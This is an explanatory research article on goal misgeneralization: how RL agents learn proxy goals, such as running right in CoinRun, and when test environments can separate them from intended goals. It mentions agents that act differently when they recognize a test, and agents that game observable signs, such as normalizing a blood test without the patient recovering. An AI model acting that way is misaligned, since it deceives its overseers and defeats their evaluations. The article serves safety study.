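# Proxy goals that no test environment can tell apart from the intended goal

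## Proxy goals and how environment perturbations expose them

A proxy goal is a goal that an artificial agent pursues instead of the one its designers intended, and that earned the agent the same or nearly the same reward during training. An agent with a proxy goal can appear to behave perfectly as long as its environment resembles the training environment. Researchers usually detect a proxy goal by deliberately changing the environment and watching what the agent does. This has worked in video games and mazes, where they can move any object they like. The method only works if someone can build a situation in which the proxy goal and the intended goal would lead to different actions, and for some pairs of goals that may be impossible until the agent is already in use.

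Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The *agent* is the system that chooses actions. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on, such as one level of a game. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment changes in response. The designers supply a *reward*, a number computed from what happened, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that turns observations into actions. Today the policy is usually a neural network. The *training distribution* is the set of environments used in training and how often each one appears.

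The policy is rewarded only for what it does in the training environments. If two goals lead to the same actions in all of those environments, pursuing either one earns the same reward, so the training signal does not favour either goal. The *intended goal* is the one the designers want the agent to pursue in every situation it will meet, including situations that did not occur in training.

### Competent at the wrong thing

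*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a proxy instead of the intended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They contrasted it with the more familiar failure outside the training distribution, in which a system stops doing anything sensible.

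*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that shows both failures. The agent moves through a simulated 3D landscape and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. In training, a partner bot often visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost competence and got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still avoided every obstacle, but it kept following the anti-expert and incurring penalties, even though it could observe its past reward. It finished with a reward far below zero, whereas an agent that did nothing or acted at random would usually have finished with 0 or 1.

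The reward function in that experiment was correct, since it rewarded the agent only for visiting the right sphere, not for following the partner. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) use this point in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* to distinguish goal misgeneralization from *specification gaming*, where the agent exploits a badly chosen reward.

To say that an agent "pursues" a goal is here a claim about behaviour, with no claim that the network stores a goal anywhere. Langosco and colleagues make it precise as follows. Take a recorded run $\tau$ of the agent. Compute how probable the run would be if it came from some goal-directed policy, averaging over possible goals $R$:

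$$P_{\text{goal}}(\tau)=\sum_R w(R)\,P(\tau\mid R),$$

where $w(R)$ is the prior weight on each goal. Then compute $P_{\text{none}}(\tau)$, the probability of the same run under a mixture of policies with no goal at all. The agent misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its runs, $P_{\text{goal}}(\tau) > P_{\text{none}}(\tau)$. In a small grid world the test worked: runs that headed for the goal's old location counted as goal-directed with probability 0.9999, while runs from a policy that had memorized a path and otherwise wandered came out at 0.0674.

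*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition never formally specifies how low "low reward" must be. Langosco and colleagues concede that the probabilities become intractable in large environments. Shah and colleagues add the requirement that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new environment, because otherwise its failure might just be inability.

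### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The agent starts at the far left and a single coin sits at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. A level ends when the agent touches an obstacle, collects the coin, or reaches 1,000 steps. Only the coin gives reward. A program generates the levels, so new ones are easy to produce.

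Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always against the right-hand wall. Getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end therefore earned the same reward in every level. Then they placed the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ran straight past the coin to the end of the level.

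It did sometimes pick the coin up, and here a raw score misleads. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, which sounds like a partial success. But a script that did nothing except move or jump to the right got the coin in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the remaining 3.63 points came from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level the trained agent jumped against the right wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it. (Their scoring differs from that of Langosco and colleagues, so the two sets of figures do not compare directly.)

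Moving the coin is an *environment perturbation*, a deliberate change to one or more factors of an environment to see how the agent responds. The tester picks a factor that training held constant and works out what each candidate goal would lead the agent to do if that factor changed. The tester then makes the change and observes what the agent does.

A perturbation can be uninformative for two reasons. First, it may destroy the agent's competence, so its failure reveals little about its goal. Langosco and colleagues, in their slides on the paper, give the example of a CoinRun agent that fails because a change of contrast has corrupted its view of the game. Second, the candidate goals may all lead to the same behaviour. Moving the coin rules out "get the coin" but leaves at least two other candidates, "move right" and "go to the wall at the end", which both send the character to the same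 place.

To decide between those two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it carried on through, so "move right" fits its behaviour better. Oddly, the part of the network that estimates future reward (the "critic") gave its highest values when the character stood just in front of the wall, and across 950 game images, whether a coin was present made no discernible difference to those values. Training had produced one proxy in the agent's actions and a different one in the critic's estimates, and revealing this took a second perturbation designed to tell the two apart.

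Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents that differed in how often the coin appeared in a random place during training. Randomizing just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah and colleagues got a similar improvement by placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training. Their *coinrun videos* show that this agent then sought the coin wherever it was, while an agent that had only seen coins at the very end missed coins placed elsewhere and ran out of time.

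The proxy was harder to remove in a companion experiment, where an agent playing a mouse learned to find cheese that always lay in the top right corner of a maze. It went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner. As the region grew, the agent performed better on fully random mazes, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

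### What lets a proxy take hold

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, the training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust capabilities. Otherwise, the agent tends to memorize sequences of actions that fail when anything changes. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended goal on the training distribution but diverge from it in the new environment.

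Both conditions are necessary, but together they are not sufficient. They are also very easy to meet. Designers aim for the first because they want robust agents, and complex environments contain many possible proxies that meet the second. Whether an agent learns the proxy depends mostly on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a given network and training algorithm to settle on some solutions before others. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn the proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended goal, either because it uses simpler features or because it provides more frequent feedback.

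Their experiments include an example of each. One agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and was then tested in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time (102 runs), excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to get there. Training had never rewarded colour over shape, so that preference came from the network and the algorithm. Another agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which uses up a key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. In training, the supply of keys had limited how many chests it could open, and it had picked up keys more often than it had opened chests.

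Predicting such outcomes is still a research problem. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies it in a controlled toy setting where agents learn to pursue one or two goal objects.

An agent can also learn a proxy goal despite some contrary evidence in training. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid world where monsters chase it and shields protect it. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time, so collecting shields was usually useful. In 200-step episodes, the agent destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though training had rewarded it for collecting apples and never for collecting shields. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly as intended.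 The 25-step episodes also contained evidence that shields were not the goal, but it had too little influence on training.

### How rare the revealing levels can be

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turned this into a question with a numerical answer. Write the intended goal as a reward function $R$ and the proxy as $\tilde R$, and let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the total reward (discounted over time) that policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$ under $R$. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal:

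$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

Training in such a level can never count against an agent that pursues the proxy well. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best achievable $V^R$ by more than a set amount $C$. (The idea is close to that of a separating environment, in which the two goals lead to observably different actions.)

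Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the training levels is distinguishing, and scale rewards so that the total for a level lies between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If one level in a hundred is distinguishing, for example, the average loss is at most 0.01. Real training never finds the exact optimum; it stops somewhere within a margin $\varepsilon$ of it. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere falls within that margin, so it is an acceptable result of training. The same policy can do very badly in deployment if most levels there are distinguishing. The proof doesn't show that training will produce this policy, which depends, again, on inductive bias.

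Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games, one with cheese usually in the corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. Under ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix, agents pursued the proxy goal in the corner maze and in keys and chests until the share reached about 10%. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The threshold differed by a factor of ten between similar mazes, so the 2% that sufficed in CoinRun is not a general rule.

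Their remedy changes which levels the agent trains on. The *regret* of a policy in a level is the gap between the best achievable reward and what the policy gets:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

A second program, the adversary, selects levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary selects such levels more and more often until the behaviour changes. In the ideal case, this method guarantees a bound on regret. If the policy can observe the whole level, a perfect policy has zero regret on every level, so a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum (the lowest possible worst-case regret) has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under any mix of levels from the same space.

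Existing methods only approximate this. In the corner maze, every regret-based method tested was robust when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training failed. The strongest combination kept a store of high-regret levels, made small random edits to them, and used an exact solver to compute the best achievable reward. It was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000. But exact solvers are only practical in toy mazes. When the same method had to estimate the best achievable reward from the highest score so far, it did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests, because agents rarely reach a high score by chance in levels with few chests.

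If the training mix contains no distinguishing levels, a method that can only replay levels from that mix has none to replay. The editing method could still succeed if its edits could create distinguishing levels, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner.

That proviso applies to every success so far. Langosco and colleagues had thought of "move right" as a possible proxy, so they could build a level with the coin somewhere else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues stress that their training method needs no prior knowledge of the proxy, which is an advance. But they knew the proxy in their own experiments, and wrote one level generator for mazes where it agrees with the intended goal and another for mazes where the two conflict. Their method also assumes that the agent can train in distinguishing levels once the adversary finds them, and that the reward there reliably favours the intended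 goal. They acknowledge that the problem may call for different assumptions if no distinguishing level is available before deployment.

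## When an environment can separate two goals

Moving the coin in CoinRun exposed the proxy because an agent seeking the coin would then go to a different place from one seeking the right-hand end. A *separating environment* is one in which an agent with the intended goal would behave observably differently from an agent with the proxy.

Whether an environment is separating depends on the agent as well as on the two goals, since a difference between goals only shows in behaviour if the agent is able to act on it. So let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the agent is capable of carrying out. For a goal $R$ and an environment $E$, let $B_E(R)$ be the set of behaviours that an observer might record when the agent follows a policy in $\Pi$ that is best for $R$. (It is a set because several policies can tie for best.) The environment separates the intended goal $R$ from the proxy $\tilde R$ when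 the two sets have nothing in common:

$$B_E(R)\cap B_E(\tilde R)=\varnothing .$$

Whatever the observer records is then compatible with at most one of the two goals.

The distinguishing levels of Abdel Sadek and colleagues may not meet this standard, because only some of the policies that are best for the proxy need to do badly by the intended goal. Suppose a mouse is heading for the corner and has two equally short paths, one of which runs over the cheese. Training in that maze can penalize the proxy, because the mouse will sometimes take the path that misses the cheese. A single test there may not reveal the proxy, because the mouse may happen to take the path over the cheese.

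### Two goals that share a path

Take a state $x$ that always leads to a state $y$ one step later, and suppose that nothing else leads to $y$. Two agents both discount the future by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a reward that is one step away counts for 0.9 of its size. Agent A gets a reward of 1 at $x$ and nothing at $y$. Agent B gets nothing at $x$ and 1.11 (exactly 10/9) at $y$. If $q$ is the probability that an agent at $x$ goes on to reach $y$, then arriving at $x$ is worth

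$$V = r(x) + 0.9\,q\,r(y).$$

As long as $q=1$, this comes to 1 for agent A and to $0.9\times 1.11 = 1$ for agent B. Both agents go to $x$ if a rival state is worth 0.8, and both go to the rival if it is worth 1.2. Changing the rival's value therefore can't distinguish the agents.

If a trapdoor between $x$ and $y$ ends the episode half the time, arriving at $x$ is still worth 1 to agent A, but only 0.5 to agent B. The rival is worth 0.8, so agent A goes to $x$ and agent B goes to the rival. This environment therefore separates the two goals.

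The change has to be large enough. If the trapdoor opens only 10% of the time, the route is worth 0.9 to agent B, still more than the alternative's 0.8. The tester would need a risk above 20% or a better alternative. Adding three idle steps between $x$ and $y$ would also work, because it cuts the route's value to agent B to about 0.73, which is below 0.8. The simplest change would be a separate door that opens straight onto $y$, because agent A has no reason to use it.

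Each of these changes interferes with the link between $x$ and $y$. If the designers cannot interfere with it, agent B makes the same choices as agent A in every environment they build, so building more environments does not help distinguish the two goals. The goals remain indistinguishable until the agent meets a situation in deployment where the link sometimes fails.

### What a usable test needs

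Even if designers know that a separating environment exists, they can run a test in it only if they can control the factor that ties the two goals together, which in the example is the passage. They could repaint $x$, move it, or surround it with obstacles to produce a large and varied set of environments, and agents A and B could still behave identically in all of them.

An environment can separate the two goals only if the agent has the means and the skill to act on the difference between them. If agent B cannot reach the rival state, it goes to $x$ because nothing better is available. If agent B cannot tell that there is a trapdoor, $x$ looks as good to it as before, and it again makes the same choice as agent A.

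A test can still be informative when the agent cannot achieve its goal in it. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) looked for the environments that reveal most about an agent's goals. They generated sets of 100 random mazes with three goal squares each, and their selection rule often picked mazes in which walls cut off all three. The agents in their model choose evenly between equally good options. With the goals out of reach but plenty of open floor, such an agent wandered uniformly, which showed that all the squares it could reach gave the same reward, because it would have favoured any square that gave more.

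The agent also has to act in the test as it would in the same situation outside a test. If it recognizes tests and behaves differently in them, the tester learns only how it behaves when tested, and an agent with the proxy goal may have good reason to behave well then.

Finally, someone has to be able to score the result. Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that reward functions may be wrong in unusual cases, and environments that separate two goals tend to be unusual. Testing is less demanding than training, which needs a reward that ranks the two behaviours correctly. A tester only needs to tell the behaviours apart and know which goal each one fits, though even this is impossible if they differ only in an effect nobody can observe.

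### Four kinds of pairs

How much a proxy matters, and whether testing can find it, depends on where its separating environments lie.

| Intended goal and proxy | Separating environments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent everywhere | None exist | "Maximize points" and "maximize twice the points" |
| Different only where the agent will never be | Some exist, but none occur in deployment | Two goals for a robot lawnmower that differ only on the Moon |
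| Separable but not yet tested | Some occur in deployment, and the designers could build one | The CoinRun agent before anyone moved the coin |
| Inseparable in testing yet different in deployment | Some occur in deployment, but the designers can build none | The goals of agents A and B, if designers cannot alter the passage and deployment does |

Two goals are *behaviourally equivalent* if they lead to the same best behaviour in every possible environment, in which case it doesn't matter which one the agent has. A proxy that testing could separate from the intended goal, but hasn't yet, is dangerous, and the remedy is more and better testing. That remedy fails only for a proxy that no test environment can separate from the intended goal but that leads to different behaviour in deployment.

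A pair of goals can move from one row of the table to another as test environments and deployment conditions change. An environment is *constructible* if the designers can simulate or build it, run it safely and score it. Which environments qualify depends on money, time and the quality of simulators. The situations an agent meets in deployment also change, because people use products in ways the designers never planned. Classifying a proxy as "different only where the agent will never be" is therefore a prediction about where the agent will be used.

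Testing can also err by separating goals that lead to the same behavior everywhere the system will be used. Designers could simulate the Moon and find that their lawnmower has the wrong one of the two possible goals, even though it would mow every lawn on Earth correctly.

### An experimenter who can build anything

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) almost completely answers the question of how much a tester could learn if they could build any environment. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function an agent is optimizing from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the problem, had already noted its main difficulty, which is that in general infinitely many reward functions fit an agent's behaviour in a single environment.

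Amin and Singh divide this ambiguity into two kinds. *Representational unidentifiability* arises because different numbers can express the same incentives. An agent with rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) in four states behaves exactly like one with rewards of (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), because the second set is the first shifted and rescaled. Amin and Singh also include constant rewards in this category. An agent that gets the same reward everywhere has no reason to prefer any behaviour and might do anything, so no observation can rule out a constant reward.

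*Experimental unidentifiability* is the ambiguity that remains because the experiment was not informative enough. Two reward functions may both fit what the agent did in one environment but lead to different behavior in another.

To draw the line between the two, Amin and Singh define behavioural equivalence formally. Let $\mathrm{OPT}(E,R)$ be the set of policies that are optimal for reward $R$ in environment $E$. Then $R$ and $R'$ are behaviourally equivalent if

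$$\mathrm{OPT}(E,R)=\mathrm{OPT}(E,R')\quad\text{for every environment } E \text{ on the same states,}$$

whatever its actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. They prove that this holds exactly when one reward function turns into the other by multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant. So there is an easy check. Rescale each (non-constant) reward function so that its worst state scores 0 and its best state scores 1. If the two lists of numbers now match, the goals are equivalent, and if they don't, some environment gives them different sets of optimal policies.

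The proof shows how to construct that environment. If the two goals disagree about which state is best or worst, a choice between two states is enough to separate them. Suppose they agree on those but disagree about some other state $s$, which scores 0.3 under the first goal and 0.7 under the second. The environment then offers a choice between $s$ for certain and an even gamble between the best state and the worst. The gamble is worth 0.5 under both goals, so an agent with the first goal takes the gamble and an agent with the second takes $s$.

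For rewards of this kind, any two goals can therefore be separated in principle. Agents A and B, for example, have goals that rank $x$ and $y$ in opposite orders, so a test that offered the two states separately would reveal the difference. When two such goals cannot be separated in practice, it is because of limits on what the designers can build or what the agent can do.

Amin and Singh use the same gamble to discover an unknown reward function. Their "omnipotent experimenter" can set the transition probabilities to any values, and observes an optimal agent whose goal assigns a reward to each of $d$ states.

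The first stage is a knockout tournament to find the best state. The experimenter pairs up the states and, in each pair, lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the partner state. If the agent stays in $s$, the reward in $s$ is at least as high as in its partner. A single environment can include $d/2$ of these comparisons, so each environment eliminates half of the remaining candidates, and after about $\log_2 d$ environments only the best state is left. A second tournament finds the worst state.

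In the second stage, the experimenter compares every other state with the best and worst states. In state $s$, the agent can either stay for good or accept a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. If it accepts, $s$ is worth no more than the gamble, and the experimenter raises $\alpha$ in the next environment. If it stays, the experimenter lowers $\alpha$. Each round halves the range of possible values for $s$, and each environment can test all the states in parallel.

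The whole procedure determines the rescaled reward function to within $\varepsilon$ after $O(\log(d/\varepsilon))$ experiments. With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, it takes seven environments to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven for the measurements, or 21 in all.

Designers who test for a proxy have an even easier task, because they know the goal they intended and only need to check whether the agent's goal matches it. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) prove in *Value Alignment Verification* that a tester who can build any environment needs only two. With those two, the tester can determine whether the agent would do well enough, to within a chosen tolerance, in every environment with the same states and intended reward.

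The proof assumes the tester can see the agent's whole policy in both environments, and that the agent is rational, meaning it always takes an action that is optimal for some reward function. If the tester can only watch a black-box agent act and cannot assume it is rational, no finite number of observations can verify exact alignment. For example, an agent that picks at random between one good action and one bad one will pass ten checks in a row about once in a thousand attempts.

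Still, 21 environments, or two, is very few. If designers could build any environment, the number of possible situations would not be much of an obstacle to testing.

### An experimenter who can only build walls

Amin and Singh's gamble needs a machine that can take the agent from any state directly to the best or the worst one. They call it unrealistic to imagine that an experimenter can influence the environment so freely, and the second half of their paper is about an experimenter who must choose from a restricted set of environments.

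Each observation rules out some reward functions. An experimenter limited to a certain set of environments can at most try them all, and choosing among them cleverly won't separate the reward functions that remain after that.

Choosing environments carefully can save time. Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule: choose the environment that guarantees the largest cut in the volume of remaining reward functions, even if the agent responds in the least informative way. They prove that this rule, given more experiments by a logarithmic factor, rules out nearly as much as the best possible strategy could guarantee with $n$ experiments. But that best strategy draws on the same restricted set of environments, so the guarantee doesn't help with two goals that no environment in the set can separate.

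Amin and Singh tested the rule on a 10-by-10 grid where the experimenter could only put up walls. One square gave the simulated agent a reward of 10, five squares gave 1, and the other 94 gave nothing. The discount factor was 0.8. The task was to infer the reward of every square. They scored each estimate by its largest error on any square and averaged the scores over 20 simulations.

With only one maze to learn from, a standard inference method never got the error down to 5, even after a range of settings was tried on each of 100 random mazes. Repeated experiments reduced the error much further. After 25 mazes, the greedy rule had an error of 0.2687, compared with 0.9691 for the better of two strategies that picked mazes at random. The greedy rule had reached about the same error (0.9678) after only 16 mazes.

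The gap matters because an estimate that missed one of the small rewards entirely would have an error of 1, so an average of 0.97 is poor evidence that the random strategies had found them all. The random strategies' results also seemed to level off. Amin and Singh suggest that these strategies may already have extracted all the information in the kinds of maze they typically drew. If so, more mazes of those kinds would have remained consistent with the wrong estimate.

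The setup behind these figures also made the goals easier to tell apart, because the experimenter saw what the agent would do from every square of each maze. That shows much more than a single run from start to finish.

Adding walls can separate many tied goals when those goals concern places. In one of Amin and Singh's illustrations, an agent always takes the shortest path to a certain square. It may want only that square, or a second square on the way may also give a small reward. With new walls in place, the agent goes to the second square when the first is at least 11 steps away and the second at most 4, which shows that the second square is also rewarded. But walls could not separate agents A and B as long as every maze preserved the one-way passage from $x$ to $y$.

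### How different two environments must be

Two environments can look very different and still both fail to separate the same goals. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact condition for when two environments differ enough to separate such goals.

Their setting differs slightly from that of Amin and Singh. Rewards may depend on the action as well as the state, and the agent gets a bonus, weighted by a number $\lambda$, for keeping its choices varied (their "entropy"). Because of this bonus, the agent takes better actions more often but not always, so its action probabilities show how strongly it prefers one action to another.

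Suppose the agent follows policy $\pi$ in an environment with transition probabilities $T$ and discount factor $\gamma$. Then every reward function of the following form explains its behaviour perfectly:

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Here $v$ can be any function that assigns a number to each state, so one environment leaves one free number per state. The last two terms move reward along the agent's path by adding some at one state and taking away the equivalent amount just before it.

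Agents A and B differ by such a move. If $v(y)=1.11$ and $v=0$ everywhere else, the terms add 1.11 to the reward at $y$ and subtract $0.9\times1.11\approx1$ from the reward at $x$, which turns agent A's goal into agent B's. In an environment with a trapdoor that opens half the time, the same $v$ would subtract only 0.5 at $x$. The result would no longer be agent B's goal, so this environment can separate the two goals.

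With two environments, a reward function has to fit the agent's behaviour in both. It must therefore take the form above with some $v^1$ in the first environment and some $v^2$ in the second. Setting the two expressions equal gives a system of linear equations in $2|\mathcal S|$ unknowns, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. Rolland and colleagues prove that the behaviour determines the reward function, up to an added constant, if and only if

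$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_{|\mathcal A|}} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_{|\mathcal A|}}\end{pmatrix}=2|\mathcal S|-1,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $T^i_a$ is the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. The rank of a matrix is, roughly, the number of independent equations it contains. It can't reach $2|\mathcal S|$ here, because adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour.

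Cao, Cohen and Szpruch had already proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that two environments suffice if they are "value-distinguishing". Rolland and colleagues show that their own rank condition is equivalent and much easier to check, since a computer can calculate the rank directly.

The condition is usually easy to meet. Rolland and colleagues generated random transition probabilities for 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was $2\times18-1=35$ for all 100 random seeds. On a grid of 100 squares, two environments met the condition when the agent's moves went astray with a weight of 0.4 in one and 0.2 in the other.

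But suppose both environments preserve the one-way passage from $x$ to $y$ and have a discount factor of 0.9. Then the $v$ that turns agent A's goal into agent B's has the same effect in both environments, however much they differ elsewhere. The system loses at least one more independent equation, so the condition fails. Adding more environments with the same passage doesn't help. To separate the two goals, a change has to affect the link between $x$ and $y$.

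Meeting the condition is not always enough in practice either. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) construct a case where the condition holds but a tester could still mistake a goal for its opposite. The environment has two states. In one of them, the true goal gives a reward of 1 per step and the opposite goal gives −1.

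In the first environment, the agent's actions have no effect on where it goes next, so its behaviour fits both goals equally well. In the second, one action in one state shifts the odds by a small amount $\beta$. The rank condition holds for any $\beta$ above zero, but when $\beta$ is tiny, the agent gains almost nothing by choosing well, and the opposite goal explains its behaviour nearly as well as the true one. Mistaking the opposite goal for the true one matters more in a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to stay in the rewarded state. A policy trained on the opposite goal leaves at every opportunity and falls short of the best policy by about 4.81.

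Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle that measures how differently two environments constrain the reward function. In their grid-world experiment, wind pushed the agent north in one environment and east in the other. With stronger wind, the angle was larger and the inferred rewards were closer to the true ones. Similarly, a 10% risk from the trapdoor changes the route's value to agent B but not which route it chooses.

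### Ties that no environment breaks

Rolland and colleagues also found a kind of ambiguity that remains no matter how many environments are used. It arises whenever the state includes an *exogenous* variable, such as weather or customer demand, that changes over time without any influence from the agent or the rest of the state.

Suppose one agent gets extra reward whenever the wind blows from the north and another agent does not. Neither can affect the wind, so the extra reward never changes what the first agent decides.

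Rolland and colleagues confirmed this on a windy grid with 400 states. They observed agents under different distributions of wind, which narrowed down the reward function until they had observed four agents. Further agents didn't narrow it any more, although it was still not fully determined. Even so, a policy trained on the incomplete estimate was optimal under a new distribution of wind.

They prove a general version of this. The reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour in two environments all yield an optimal policy in a third exactly when observing the agent in the third would rule out none of them. Otherwise, at least one of them leads to a worse policy there. Villin and colleagues put a bound on the resulting loss and find that part of it does not shrink with further observation of behaviour in the original environments.

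This lets designers calculate whether a tie is harmless, but only if they can specify the transition probabilities of the third environment. That is easy for a simulated grid but hard for deployment, because they would need to know in advance how its transition probabilities differ from those in their tests.

Assumptions about the goal can sometimes make up for missing environments. Rolland and colleagues also studied a standard economic model of a firm that invests under random shocks to its productivity, which are again exogenous. The matrix for two such environments had rank 552, but identifying the reward function required rank 799. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (the firm's output, its existing capital and its new investment), they could determine the reward function exactly. The same step is riskier in a search for proxies,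 because a tester who assumes that the agent's goal depends only on a few known quantities excludes every proxy that involves something else.

Ties that involve an exogenous variable are also harmless only while the agent can't affect that variable. An agent that gets extra reward from a north wind behaves just like an otherwise identical agent that is indifferent to the wind, on any grid where neither can control it. If both agents get a switch that controls the wind, the first will use it to make the wind blow from the north.

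## Proxies tied to abstract or unobservable properties

In CoinRun, a tester can move the coin by editing the program that draws the level. Many goals that designers care about, such as a patient recovering or a diamond staying in its vault, concern properties that a tester can't edit this way. These are *latent properties*, which nobody observes directly and designers infer from signs such as a blood test or a camera image. If the designers also reward the agent according to those signs, the agent may learn to pursue the signs.

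A test of such an agent can fail in two ways. It may be impossible to change the property without also changing the sign, so no test can make the agent choose between them. Or the two may be easy to separate (a thief could hang a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera), but the designers can check only the camera image, so they cannot tell whether the agent did the right thing.

### Variables that cannot move separately

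The philosopher James Woodward holds that one variable causes another if some possible intervention on the first brings about a regular change in the second. To apply this to several variables at once, an experimenter has to be able to change one and hold the others still. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, discusses when that makes sense, and his condition goes by the name of *independent fixability*. For two variables $X$ and $Y$ it comes to this:

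$$\text{for every possible value } x \text{ of } X \text{ and } y \text{ of } Y,\ \text{someone could set } X=x \text{ and } Y=y \text{ together.}$$

Here, "could" covers every combination, regardless of cost or technology, except those that are impossible by definition, by mathematics or because of what things consist of.

Total cholesterol fails the condition. In a simplified version, it is the sum of LDL and HDL, so it can't change unless at least one of them does. Designers can still find out whether the goal of an agent that chooses treatments is a low total or a low LDL. Suppose one treatment leaves the patient with an LDL of 100 and an HDL of 60, for a total of 160, and another leaves an LDL of 120 and an HDL of 30, for a total of 150. An agent whose goal is a low total chooses the second treatment, and an agent whose goal is a low LDL chooses the first. One choice where the two goals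 lead to different treatments is enough to tell them apart, so the designers don't need every combination of values.

A test can sometimes separate a proxy from the intended goal even when one property mathematically determines the other. The side of a square determines its area, so an agent that wants long sides and an agent that wants large areas will agree about any two squares, but they can disagree about gambles. Suppose each agent can choose either a square with a side of 2.1 or an even chance of a side of 1 or 3. The agent that wants long sides takes the certain square, because the average side in the gamble is only 2. The agent that wants large areas gambles, because the average area is 5, against 4.41 for the certain square. If the relationship were linear, as between degrees Celsius and Fahrenheit, no gamble would separate the two goals, and they would be behaviourally equivalent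 by the theorem of Amin and Singh.

So a link that holds by definition is rarely dangerous, because it also holds in deployment. The dangerous links are like the passage from $x$ to $y$ in the example of agents A and B. There, $x$ and $y$ satisfy Woodward's condition, because someone with more control than the designers could visit one without the other.

It is easy to mistake a link created by how data are recorded for one that holds in the world. If designers define "recovered" as "has a normal blood test", recovery and the test result become a single variable in their records but remain separate in their patients. An agent that learns to normalize the blood test without the patient recovering will then look perfect in every report.

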